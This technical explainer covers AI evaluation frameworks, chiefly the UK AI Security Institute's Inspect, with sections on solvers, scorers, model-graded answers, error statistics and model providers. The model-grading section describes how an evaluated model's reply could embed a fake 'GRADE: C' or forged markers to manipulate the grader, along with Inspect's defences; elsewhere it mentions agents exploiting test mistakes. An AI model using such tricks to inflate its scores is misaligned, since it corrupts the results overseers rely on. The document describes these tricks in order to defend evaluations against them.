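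For models of this size, Qian and colleagues recommend the cloze format, which won 76% of its pairings against other formats. With models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, its win rate fell to 61%, while that of lettered options rose from 20% to 38%. They tested only three of these larger models, and there is no independent standard for which setup is right. Still, the trend fits the older results. Log-probabilities of full answers work well for tracking a small base model through training, and written answers are a better test of a finished assistant.

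### OpenAI Evals: from completion functions to solvers

OpenAI Evals was designed to test systems that could include more than a model. Its basic unit was the completion function. Spice AI's *The Completion Function Protocol*, a copy of OpenAI's guide, defines this as any code that accepts a prompt, as plain text or a list of chat messages, and returns an object containing the reply. The same test can therefore run on code that passes the prompt straight to GPT-4 and on code that first looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

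A tutorial for OpenAI Evals compares three systems on one dataset by changing only the completion function between runs. The systems are GPT-4o mini alone, the same model with relevant text retrieved from a file, and the model with both retrieval and an instruction to reason step by step.

The weakness of this design is that the test fixes the prompt before the completion function receives it. An author who develops a test with a chat model will tend to write a prompt that works well for chat models, which puts everything else at a disadvantage. OpenAI came to see this as a problem and moved towards "solvers", which receive a description of the task and determine how to prompt the model. The developer's log Thought Eddies (2024) noted the change on 31 March 2024, three weeks before the first version in Inspect's changelog.

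The July 2024 version of the UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* credits OpenAI Evals with the idea of solvers and task states and describes Inspect's solvers as an evolution of it. The two interfaces are easy to confuse because both pass the solver an object called `TaskState`. The main difference is that OpenAI's solver returns a result containing the answer, while Inspect's returns the `TaskState` itself, with any changes the solver has made.

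This small change makes solvers much easier to combine. Each solver takes a state and returns a state, so its output is valid input for the next one, and a tester can chain any number of them. The chain also takes a state and returns a state, so it is a solver too.

### Following a chain through Inspect

A `TaskState` holds the conversation in `messages` and the model's latest reply in `output`. It also keeps the sample's metadata and the original input, in case a solver rewrites the prompt. Each solver receives the state and a function called `generate`, which sends the conversation to the model, adds the reply to `messages` and stores it in `output`.

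Take the question about Hannah's sweater, with a system message added to the chain from the earlier example:

1. `system_message()` inserts a general instruction at the start of the conversation, for example that the model should read each story carefully.
2. `chain_of_thought()` rewrites the question so that it tells the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer on a separate line.
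3. `generate()` calls the model. The conversation now has three messages: the instruction, the rewritten question and the reply.
4. `self_critique()` sends the original question and the reply to a model for criticism, adds the criticism to the conversation as a message from the user, and calls the model under test again.

The finished conversation has five messages and takes three model calls to produce. The scorer receives the revised answer. By default the model criticises its own work, but the tester can name a different model as the critic.

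The order of the solvers matters. If `chain_of_thought()` came after `generate()`, the model would give its first reply without the instruction to reason, and the instruction would only affect the revision. Inspect can't detect this mistake, because both orders are valid programs.

The prompts inside ready-made solvers can also affect results. The critique prompt for `self_critique()` in the 2024 documentation described a good answer as one that "NEVER refuses to answer". This is harmless in a test of knowledge, but in a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, it would push the model towards complying. A tester who added `self_critique()` as a routine improvement could therefore measure the effect of that sentence instead. The solver accepts a replacement prompt, and writing one is worthwhile for safety tests.

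When Inspect came out, a task listed its solvers under `plan`, which is now called `solver`. The `chain()` function joins several solvers into one that the tester can name and reuse. A solver can make Inspect skip the remaining steps in a chain by setting the state's `completed` field to true.

### Multiple choice and branching

Inspect's built-in `multiple_choice()` solver adds the lettered options to the prompt, calls the model and converts the letter in the reply back into one of the sample's choices. It can also accept questions with several correct letters, and the model must then give all of them to get the point. In HELM's terms, the solver uses the joint method with a written answer.

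It therefore works with any model that can hold a conversation and follow formatting instructions, which includes nearly every model AISI needs to test. It is a poor choice for small base models, for the same reason that GPT-NeoX-20B did badly with letters. Inspect can request log-probabilities from model providers that return them, but a researcher who mainly wants to score fixed answers on base models is better off with EleutherAI's harness.

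Models sometimes favour a particular position in the list of options, so Inspect can shuffle them. In 2024 this was a solver setting. The current tutorial from the UK AI Security Institute shuffles the options when loading the dataset, using a fixed seed, so the order is the same in every run and does not depend on the solver.

For anything that the built-in parts don't cover, the tester writes a solver. This version of the capital-city example gives a hint only if the model asks for one:

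```python
@solver
def hint_on_request():
    async def solve(state, generate):
        state = await generate(state)              # the first reply
        reply = state.output.completion.strip()    # without spaces at the ends
        if reply == "NEED_HINT":
            message = "Hint: " + state.metadata["hint"]
            state.messages.append(ChatMessageUser(content=message))
            state = await generate(state)          # the second reply
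        return state
    return solve
```

`async` and `await` let Inspect work on other samples while it waits for a reply. A solver with a loop in place of the `if`, and the results of tool calls in place of the hint, would be a simple agent. This is why Inspect can treat an agent as a solver.

Custom code can have ordinary bugs. If the model replies "NEED_HINT, please", the comparison fails, the solver returns that text as the final answer, and the scorer marks it wrong. The log will show what happened, but someone who sees only the score might conclude that the model doesn't know the capital of Australia.

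### Changing the solver and keeping the test

This code runs the sweater test three times, each time with a different solver:

```python
plain     = generate()
reasoned  = chain(chain_of_thought(), generate())
critiqued = chain(chain_of_thought(), generate(), self_critique())

for method in [plain, reasoned, critiqued]:
    eval(false_belief(), solver=method, model="openai/gpt-4")
```

Every run uses the same stories, targets and scorer, so if the score rises from the first run to the second by more than chance would explain, the instruction to reason is responsible. HELM's adaptation settings allow some comparisons of this kind, such as between different numbers of solved examples. OpenAI's completion functions allow more, but they have to work from the prompt supplied by the test. Inspect's solvers let the tester control the whole conversation.

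Solvers and scorers are separate in the code, but some scorers depend on what the solver did. The UK AI Security Institute tells users to pair `multiple_choice()` with the `choice()` scorer. If a tester replaces that solver with plain `generate()`, the model doesn't see the options, because they are stored apart from the question and `multiple_choice()` adds them to the prompt. In the Institute's example for MATH, a set of competition problems, the scorer looks for a last line that starts with "ANSWER:", and the solver adds the instruction to write that line. A new solver without that instruction would score close to zero even if it solved the problems correctly.

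Test authors can prevent much of this by putting instructions about the answer's format in the dataset or in the task's `setup` step, but they don't have to. Before trusting a comparison between solvers, a tester should read a few of the answers marked wrong to check whether they are.

The largest recent score differences from changing the solver come from agents, where the scaffold acts as the solver. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several from tests in which a model repairs faults in real software. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. On another version of the benchmark, independent testers found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The same paper reports that developers present gains of 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful progress.

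These comparisons did not use Inspect, and scaffolds made by different companies differ in many ways at once, so the figures are weak evidence of which part of a scaffold helped. They do show that an agent's score means little unless the reader knows which scaffold the model used. Inspect helps modestly by recording the solver's name and settings in the log beside the score. It can do this because the `@solver` line above a solver's definition registers the solver by name.

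## How an answer is scored

After the solver finishes a sample, Inspect passes the final state and the target to the scorer, which returns a `Score` for the metrics to summarise. Scorers range from a search for one word to a panel of language models.

### Matching text

Every `Score` has a value. It can also include an `answer`, the text the scorer took from the reply, and an `explanation`, which is often the full reply or a grader's reasoning. Both help show why a sample failed.

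A score's value is usually a letter, which the metrics convert to a number: C for correct (1), P for partially correct (0.5), I for incorrect (0) and N for no answer (0). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers* guide, the default conversion turns any string it doesn't recognise into 0. If a custom scorer returned "pass" for every right answer, accuracy would be zero until the test's author supplied a conversion.

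The UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* guide lists several ready-made scorers that compare text. `includes()` looks for the target anywhere in the reply, `match()` looks for it at the end by default, and `exact()` requires the whole reply to equal the target. They would treat three possible replies about Hannah's sweater, where the target is "pantry", as follows:

| Reply | `includes()` | `match()` | `exact()` |
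|---|---|---|---|
| pantry | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| In the pantry, where she put it | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| In the bucket and not the pantry | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |

`includes()` accepts the wrong answer in the last row, `exact()` rejects the right one in the middle row, and `match()` makes both mistakes. The tester can avoid most of this by telling the model to end with "ANSWER:" and its answer, and then using the `answer()` scorer, which reads only what follows that word. The tester can also write a scorer:

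```python
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])    # computed over all the scores
def one_place(places=["pantry", "bucket"]):
    async def score(state, target):
        reply = state.output.completion.lower()
        named = [p for p in places if p in reply]
        right = named == [target.text]     # the right place and no other
        return Score(
            value=CORRECT if right else INCORRECT,
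            answer=", ".join(named),
            explanation=reply,
        )
    return score
```

This scorer scores all three replies correctly but fails on "In the pantry, not the bucket". An author can keep adding rules, but free-text replies will usually include another exception.

Some answers can be scored more strictly. For multiple-choice questions, `choice()` compares the selected letter with the target and reverses any shuffling by the solver. `math()` checks whether two expressions are equivalent, so 2x+3 and 3+2x count as the same answer. As a precaution, it never runs the model's text as Python. Inspect also has scorers for log-probabilities.

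### Samples without a verdict

A percentage also depends on which samples count. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, a reply in the wrong format counts as incorrect, because the model is responsible for following the format. If a grading model returns no readable grade, Inspect leaves the sample out of the metrics. If the scoring code crashes, Inspect records an error and by default stops the run. If Inspect is set to continue after errors, and a run of four samples produces one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash and one unreadable grade, it reports an accuracy of 50%, because only the right and wrong answers count.

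Leaving out unreadable grades is fair if they occur at random, but they may cluster on particular subjects. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to check test items about misuse and other harms. It sometimes raised safety errors, so they had to use GPT-4o mini instead. A grader that fails on the most dangerous answers would remove the samples a safety tester cares about. If 60 of 100 answers are right, 20 are wrong and 20 have no grade, Inspect reports 75%, but the true figure could be from 60% to 80%. Inspect records the number of unscored samples beside the metric, so a reader can work out this range.

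### Grading by a model

For open-ended answers, Inspect's `model_graded_qa()` sends a grading model a prompt containing the original question, the reply, the target and some instructions. The target can be guidance, such as "The answer should name Paris", instead of a reference answer. The grader reasons about the reply and ends with `GRADE: C` or `GRADE: I`, and Inspect extracts the letter. `model_graded_fact()` works the same way but checks only whether the reply contains a particular fact.

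By default, the grader receives the original question and the final answer but not the conversation between them. In the capital-city test, its input would not show whether the model had needed a hint. The tester can include the whole conversation with `include_history=True`.

The model under test writes the reply, so the reply could contain text that manipulates the grader, such as "GRADE: C" or a forged marker followed by new instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* guide describes several defences. Inspect reads only the last grade in the grader's output. It also adds a random code to the markers around each part of the prompt, and tells the grader to treat anything resembling a marker without the code as part of the answer. Inspect generates the code after the model has replied, so the model can't copy it. Even with these defences, a reply could persuade the grader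 with ordinary prose.

The user can choose a grader through a *model role*, a named slot that Inspect fills when the run starts. Adding `--model-role grader=google/gemini-2.5-pro` to the command assigns Gemini to the role without changing the task. If neither the task nor the user names a grader, the model under test grades its own answers.

This default is convenient for a first trial because it needs only one model, but it is a poor basis for published results. The grader changes whenever the evaluated model does, so a comparison between two models also compares two graders. Including the target answer makes self-grading more reliable, since a model that can't answer a question correctly can still compare its reply with the target.

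*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, gives an idea of how large the effect could be. It compared a model grader's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of two of the paper's authors, who worked from official answers. The model and the humans agreed on 88.3% of answers. The model failed 10.8% that the humans had accepted and passed 0.9% that they had rejected, so GPT-4o scored 72.0% with human grading and 62.1% with the model's. If one grader is this strict with every model, the ranking may stay the same, but if each model grades itself, a 10-point gap between two models could come entirely from one being a harsher grader.

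Models may also favour their own writing. This is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may prefer its own text simply because the text is better. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from AISI, propose a regression that separates these explanations:

$$\text{score} \sim \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{grader} + \beta_2\,\text{model} + \beta_3\,(\text{grader} \times \text{model})$$

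Here β<sub>1</sub> measures how lenient a grader is in general, β<sub>2</sub> measures how good a model's answers are, and β<sub>3</sub> measures any extra marks a grader gives its own model after the regression has allowed for both. The full version predicts a position on a hidden scale, which it then divides into grades. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure how biased real graders are.

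A tester who wants to rule out self-grading can mark the grader role as required, and Inspect then raises an error if no model is assigned to it. This would arguably be a better default, with users opting in to self-grading for trial runs.

### How AISI checks its graders

AISI relies more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice, partly because a model can pick the right option by eliminating the others. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the institute grades the answers, which are typically 100–400 words long. Experts write guidance for each question on what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. The prompt tells the grader to treat this guidance as exhaustive, to ignore outside knowledge and to accept synonyms.

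AISI then compares the grader's grades with those of human experts, typically people with PhDs in the subject. It repeats the comparison when a new system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, because a grader that grades a weak model's answers accurately may be less accurate on a stronger model's. For each set of questions, experts usually grade 50 of the new system's answers.

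AISI measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For ordered grades, alpha penalises confusing "correct" with "incorrect" more than confusing "correct" with "partially correct". AISI typically gets values of 0.75 to 0.90 on its finished datasets. It also compared the share of answers that the grader and the experts marked correct, and found no sign of graders favouring their own output. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen contrast this result with studies of more subjective grading. Specific guidance probably makes grades depend less on the grader's preferences.

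Comparing a grader with experts on fifty answers is enough to expose a bad grader but not a small bias. If they agree on 90% of the answers, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 8 points. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists grading errors among its reasons for not drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

At AISI, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often measure accuracy only on the questions a model attempted, since a refusal may reflect training and not a lack of knowledge. Their grader prompt therefore marks refusals as N. But Inspect's default settings convert N to 0 before computing accuracy, even when each question runs only once, so a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. A tester can still tell them apart with the `frequency()` metric, which counts the original labels.

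### How reliable graders are under pressure

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested graders by altering the answers they mark. Its Judge Reliability Harness either rewrites an answer so that the grade should change, or alters only the layout or wording so that the grade should stay the same. It can also read an Inspect log and edit an agent's messages to add or remove a violation of the grading rules.

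In the agent test, which used 16 edited records of each type, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each gave the expected grade for 14 of the records with added violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 did for 11. On records edited to satisfy the rules, Claude was right on 15 and Gemini on 12. Claude was too lenient and Gemini too strict, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show. On two of the three benchmarks that included layout changes, graders had their lowest average scores when only the layout changed, for instance through extra blank lines or spaces. Dev and colleagues used only 10 to 16 original items per benchmark, so one item can change a result by 6 to 10 percentage points. Better graders are also now available. The results are a reason to test a grader on the task at hand, but they are weak evidence about which model to choose.

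Elaborate grading procedures may not help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on essays, biology questions, biology tasks for agents and harmful requests. Giving the grader one complete rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. The single-rubric grader matched or beat non-expert humans in several cases at less than a thousandth of the cost, although the human comparison was a small pilot. These results favour putting all the guidance into one request, as Inspect's default grader and AISI's own prompt do.

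Inspect also supports panels of grader models. If the tester names three graders, a sample receives a grade only when at least two of them return it. Unreadable grades don't count, so if one grade is unreadable and the other two disagree, the sample gets no score. Panels reduce the influence of one model's quirks but can't remove an error that all three share.

### Scoring a finished run again

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* guide, a tester who finds a fault in a scorer can use the `inspect score` command to apply a new one to the replies in a finished log, without running the model again. By default, the command writes a new file and keeps the old scores beside the new ones. A tester can also skip scoring during the run with `--no-score` and develop the scorer afterwards.

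Rescoring saved replies is useful for comparing graders, because they all grade the same replies and any change in the score comes from the grading. It also takes far less compute than rerunning a long agent task. However, a scorer can't inspect files in a sandbox after Inspect has deleted the container.

Rescoring with a model may not reproduce the original grades exactly, because graders usually run at a non-zero temperature and the random code that protects the prompt makes every prompt slightly different. Setting the temperature to 0 helps where the provider allows it. Because rescoring is easy, testers may also be tempted to try several graders and report the most flattering one. A published result should therefore name the grader used and mention any others tried.

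### Repeated runs

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Inspect calls each pass through the dataset an *epoch*, and a *reducer* combines a sample's scores from all epochs into one. Suppose a model gets a question right in two of five epochs. The reducers in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* guide would give these values:

| Reducer | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
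| `mean` (default) | Average score | 0.4 |
| `mode` | Most common score | 0 |
| `max` | Best score | 1 |
| `pass_at_2` | Chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds | 0.7 |
| `pass_k_2` | Chance that both of two attempts succeed | 0.1 |

For *c* successes in *n* epochs, the formula for `pass_at_k` is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the numbers above, 3 of the 10 possible pairs of attempts contain no success, which leaves 0.7.

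The right choice depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker who can retry a hack until it works needs only one success, so `pass_at_k` describes the danger better than the average. `pass_k` suits a business that wants an agent to process refunds correctly every time. AISI usually averages the scores of five answers per question. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note that scoring the best of several attempts may suit some risks better, but warn that it can reward answers that merely happen to score well with the grader.

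EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness can also repeat questions, but its default reduction, `take_first`, uses only the first reply. According to its *Scoring & Metrics* guide, if a user asks for 64 repeats and changes nothing else, the harness generates 64 replies but bases the score on only the first.

### How precise a score is

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its author could have asked, so another set would give a somewhat different score. The *standard error* estimates the size of this variation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

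$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that gets 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 53% to 67%. Many differences between models in published tables are smaller than that.

Suppose the 200 results come from 50 questions asked four times each, and the model's four results on each question are identical. The repeats add no information, so *n* is effectively 50 and the standard error is about 6.9 points. The interval runs from 46% to 74%.

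Real cases usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for related questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j, \qquad d_i = s_i - \bar{s}$$

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is how far score *i* lies above or below the average *s̄*, and the sum counts each pair of scores from the same cluster once. If scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows, but if the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. In the example with 50 questions, each score has three identical partners, so the extra term adds three times the original variance. The total variance is then four times as large, and the error, which is its square root, rises from 3.5 points to 6.9.

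Miller calculated both errors, in points, for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Related questions | Simple error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | One question in many languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Several about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The correction triples the error on DROP but barely changes it on RACE-H, so a tester can't guess the correction's size from the question format.

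Inspect handles repeated runs correctly by default, because it averages the epochs for each question before calculating the standard error. Disabling the reducer removes this averaging, so every reply is counted as a separate question. Inspect doesn't automatically group different questions that are related, such as DROP questions about the same passage. To account for that grouping, the author has to record the passage in each sample's metadata and request `stderr(cluster="passage")`.

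Repeating questions improves precision when a model's answers vary. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to certain, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires new questions. Setting the temperature to 0, as HELM does, makes the replies stable but can leave the score no more precise. In a similar example of Miller's with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature 0 always gets a question right if its probability of success was above one half, and always gets it wrong if the probability was lower. The variance of the score is then the same as for a single answer at normal temperature, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

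When two models answer the same questions, a tester should compare them question by question. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 3.5 points and their scores on the questions have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is 4.9 points if the results are treated as unrelated, but 3.5 if they are paired. Inspect's documentation suggests checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, a cruder test that can miss a real difference. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for paired comparisons and notes that its methods are decades old, but that existing statistics packages did not read results from HELM or EleutherAI's harness directly.

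### What the older harnesses report

The four harnesses start from different defaults:

| Harness | Main result | Measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Accuracy or mean for most scorers | Standard error |
| EleutherAI's harness | For multiple choice, accuracy with and without correction for length | Standard error |
| HELM | Up to seven kinds of metric | Spread over runs with different solved examples |
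| OpenAI Evals | Accuracy for text-matching tests | Bootstrap estimate |

A bootstrap draws many random samples from the results and measures how much their averages vary. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where it gives nearly the same value as the formula. A bootstrap also treats related questions as independent unless the tester resamples whole clusters.

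EleutherAI's harness divides scoring into more steps than Inspect does. *Filters* first clean up the reply, for example by extracting a number with a search pattern or taking a majority vote over repeats. The harness then computes a metric for each question, combines any repeats and averages over the dataset. One test can have several filter pipelines, so the same replies can receive both a strict score, which requires the phrase "The answer is", and a flexible one. A large gap between the two suggests that the model can answer the questions but doesn't follow the format. Inspect can do the same with two scorers, though whoever writes the test has to think of it. According to the lm-evaluation-harness's *Custom Scorers* guide, users write a Python class to have a model grade replies, whereas in Inspect this takes one line.

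OpenAI Evals came closer to Inspect here. Its `Match` template checks whether the reply begins with the right answer, `Includes` looks for the answer anywhere, and `FuzzyMatch` accepts a reply that contains the answer or forms part of it, so "pan" would be accepted when the right answer is "pantry". OpenAI also supplied model-graded templates. In the one for facts, the grader chooses among five relations between the reply and an expert's answer, including agreement, contradiction and omission of some details, which gives a developer more information than a single mark. In its guide, OpenAI also encouraged authors to test a grader against human labels, which it called a "meta-eval".

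### HELM's seven kinds of metric

In those three harnesses, the author of a test decides what to measure. HELM's creators decided in advance to measure the same seven things in every core scenario where they could:

- *Accuracy* is the usual share of right answers, or a similar measure suited to the task.
- *Calibration* compares a model's confidence with its results. Of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80%, about 80% should be right.
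- *Robustness* is accuracy after small changes to the question, such as typing errors.
- *Fairness* is accuracy after changes of dialect or of the names and pronouns in a question, along with differences in accuracy between groups.
- *Bias* covers how often generated text mentions different groups and which stereotypes it associates with them.
- *Toxicity* is the share of replies that an automatic classifier labels as abusive.
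- *Efficiency* covers the time and energy a model uses.

With 16 scenarios, the grid has 112 cells, and Liang and colleagues filled 98 of them. Some gaps are unavoidable, since a one-letter reply can't be toxic.

The grid showed weaknesses that accuracy alone would have hidden. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the model TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when HELM altered the questions slightly and counted the worst result over several versions of each. This method lowers every model's score to some extent. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, so a tester who had measured calibration on only one of these benchmarks could have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

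An Inspect scorer that checks for "pantry" would find none of this. Inspect can attach several scorers to a task, and its `grouped()` metric reports accuracy separately for each category of question, so an author could rebuild much of HELM's grid. But authors tend to measure the problems they already suspect. A fixed grid makes them look at others too, and any measurement they skip shows up as an empty cell.

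The grid's metrics have to apply to very different tasks, which makes some of them shallow. Toxicity was low on average in the core scenarios and varied little between models, so those scores did little to distinguish them. None of the seven metrics would show whether an agent found a hidden password by solving the puzzle or by exploiting a mistake in the test. That requires a scorer written by someone who knows the task. For a team with the time, the best arrangement is probably a task-specific scorer plus a short list of checks required in every test, with calibration and robustness to rewording as the first candidates.

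## One interface to many model providers

Solvers and model-graded scorers both call models, and every company has its own interface for this. Inspect puts one Python function, `generate()`, in front of all these interfaces, so a test written for one company's model can usually run unchanged on another's. The two models may still run under quite different conditions.

### Changing the model name

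In Inspect, a model's name begins with its provider. These commands give the sweater test to an OpenAI model and then to an Anthropic one:

```
inspect eval false_belief.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval false_belief.py --model anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5
```

The tester also needs each company's Python package and an account key. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* guide lists 25 built-in providers: nine AI companies with their own interfaces, three cloud platforms, six services that host open models, and seven programs that run models on the tester's own machines.

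Many models are available from more than one provider. A tester can reach Claude through Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic offers its newest tool for operating a computer only on its own interface and Google's cloud, so the same model gets an older tool on Amazon's and Microsoft's.

Inspect can run a test on several models with the same settings if the tester gives it a comma-separated list of model names. The UK AI Security Institute's *Using Models* guide describes `--model-spec`, which allows different settings for each run, such as running GPT-6 Luna once at low reasoning effort and once at high. (Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers.) Adding `--reasoning-effort medium` to the command overrides both specifications, so Inspect runs the same test twice at medium.

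### What Inspect has to translate

A call to `generate()` passes the conversation, the available tools, a rule about whether the model must use one, and the generation settings to the provider's code. This code converts them into the company's format, sends the request, and converts the reply into a standard object. It can also save the raw request and reply in the transcript, so a tester can check what Inspect sent.

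| Item | How providers differ | What Inspect does |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Some take a list of chat messages, others one block of text | Keeps one internal list and converts it |
| Tool calls | Some hosts don't support them | Can describe the tools in the prompt and read the model's calls from its text |
| Reasoning text | Companies return all of it, a summary or encrypted data | Stores it separately and sends it back on later turns |
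| Images | Plain-text interfaces can't take them | On Amazon SageMaker, drops them from plain-text prompts with a warning |
| Stop reasons | Companies signal a finished or cut-off reply differently | Uses shared labels, such as `model_length` |
| Refusals | A filter may return an error, a label or a special part of the reply | Uses the label `content_filter` if there is a signal |
| Token counts | Some hosts don't report cached tokens | Records up to four separate counts |
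| Generation settings | Many models reject some settings | Drops them with a warning or sends the nearest value |

Reasoning text is one of the harder things to handle through a common interface. When a model calls a tool, the harness sends the result back in a new request, and some providers require that request to include the reasoning that led to the call. LiteLLM gives many providers an OpenAI-style interface. Its *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* guide warns that if a client returns a tool result to a Claude model in thinking mode without the earlier thinking blocks, the request fails. It adds that OpenAI-style clients are not fully compatible with using thinking and tool calls together. This is a good reason for Inspect to have separate code for each major provider, even though most providers now offer something close to OpenAI's format.

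A safety tester can mistake a provider's block for the model's own refusal. Meta's interface signals a blocked prompt in three ways, and Inspect converts all of them to `content_filter`. When the model itself writes a refusal, there is no such signal, so the scorer has to recognise the refusal from the text. Meta also restricts an account's key after repeated policy violations, and streamed requests then return a refusal for every prompt. A tester who sends hundreds of dangerous questions could trigger this restriction and wrongly conclude that the model had refused them all.

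Token counts are harder to interpret with prompt caching, in which a provider stores the processed start of a conversation for reuse on the next turn. The UK AI Security Institute's *Caching* guide gives an example with 13,684 tokens: 22 of ordinary input, 1,711 written to the provider's cache, 11,442 read from it, and 509 of output. Anthropic charges about 25% more than its normal input rate for cache writes and 90% less for reads. At those rates, the 13,175 input tokens cost about as much as 3,300 ordinary ones.

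### Roles, private models and local weights

The grader described earlier is one example of a named role. A test author can define any other role, such as a red team that attacks a system or a blue team that defends it, and swap the models between runs. Each role can have its own settings and server.

If a service isn't on the list but copies OpenAI's interface, the tester sets its address and key and uses the `openai-api/` prefix. For anything else, the tester writes a class. In outline, with the three helper functions left out, it looks like this:

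```python
class PrivateAPI(ModelAPI):
    async def generate(self, input, tools, tool_choice, config):
        request = to_company_format(input, tools, tool_choice, config)
        reply = await send(request)
        return to_model_output(reply)
```

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Extensions* guide, this class can be in a separate Python package, which Inspect finds once the user installs it. A tester with confidential access to a company's interface can therefore keep the connecting code private without modifying Inspect.

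An unreleased model often needs no new class, because the developer can serve it in the usual format at a private address, which the tester uses in place of the provider's normal one. The UK AI Security Institute also gives instructions for using codenamed models, such as a Claude model called "pillow", through a LiteLLM proxy, a server that passes requests on to the provider. Inspect has no record of how long a conversation such a model can handle, so by default it won't start until someone supplies the length or names a similar known model. For extra security, a custom proxy can hold the real account keys so that Inspect never has them.

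Codenames can cause errors because Inspect chooses some of its translations by the model's name. Until a fix on 31 October 2026, Claude models whose names Inspect didn't recognise could fail with an error about their thinking blocks when an agent's tools changed. Inspect recognises the names of Anthropic's released models, so this fault was most likely to affect testers with early access.

Inspect can run open models with Hugging Face's Transformers library or with vLLM, which is generally much faster. Either can load an unpublished model from a folder. vLLM can also run several fine-tuned versions of one base model on a single server, if each version is stored as an adapter (a small set of changes to the weights). With Transformers, a researcher can record the model's activations, the internal values it computes while generating text.

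If two vLLM servers host models with the same name at different addresses, Inspect sends all requests to the first address. A tester comparing two builds of a model this way would test the same build twice.

### Running thousands of requests

Most of the running time of a simple test is spent waiting for replies. If each reply takes 10 seconds, 1,000 questions take almost three hours one at a time but less than two minutes with 100 requests in progress. Inspect's asynchronous design lets one computer handle that many requests at once, so the main constraint on speed is usually the provider's rate limit, the number of requests or tokens it accepts in a given period.

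By default, Inspect searches for that limit automatically. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Concurrency* guide, it starts with 20 simultaneous requests per model and doubles the number until it reaches 100 or the provider reports too many requests. After such a report, Inspect cuts the number by a fifth, at most once every 15 seconds, and later increases it slowly. After server errors and timeouts, it pauses increases but doesn't cut the number, because sending fewer requests wouldn't end an outage.

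Inspect retries a failed request after 3 seconds, then waits longer before each new attempt, up to 30 minutes at a time. If each wait is double the last, the first ten add up to about 51 minutes, so a run can look frozen when it is only waiting to retry. By default there is no limit on retries, but testers can cap their number or the total time.

Inspect can also store replies on the tester's machine and reuse them for a week. It reuses a reply only if the model's name and address, the conversation, the settings, the tools and the epoch are all the same. Without the epoch check, repeating a question five times would produce five copies of one answer.

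The model's name is the weak point because a provider can change the model behind it. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek retired the name `deepseek-v4-flash` and began answering requests for it with a newer model, V4.1 Flash. A tester who ran half a test on 9 September and the rest on 11 September, reusing stored replies for the first half, would have mixed two models under one name. Names that include a version date reduce this risk where providers offer them.

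In batch mode, Inspect collects requests and sends them together to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Together AI, which typically charge half the normal price for batches. The UK AI Security Institute's *Batch Mode* guide says batches usually finish within an hour but can take up to 24. Batch mode suits a test with one or two calls per question, but an agent that makes 50 calls in sequence could need 50 hours even if every batch took only an hour. It can also change the test itself, because Google's version doesn't support thinking or web search.

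Large runs still fail sometimes. Husain's notes on Allaire's talk give rate limits and network errors as the reasons for *eval sets*, which run a group of tasks on one or more models and keep the logs in one folder. If a task fails, Inspect retries it up to ten times by default and reuses the completed samples. If the whole run stops, the user enters the same command again, and Inspect does only the remaining work. The user can also add a model or more epochs to a finished set. For long agent runs, Inspect can save checkpoints so that it can resume a sample partway through.

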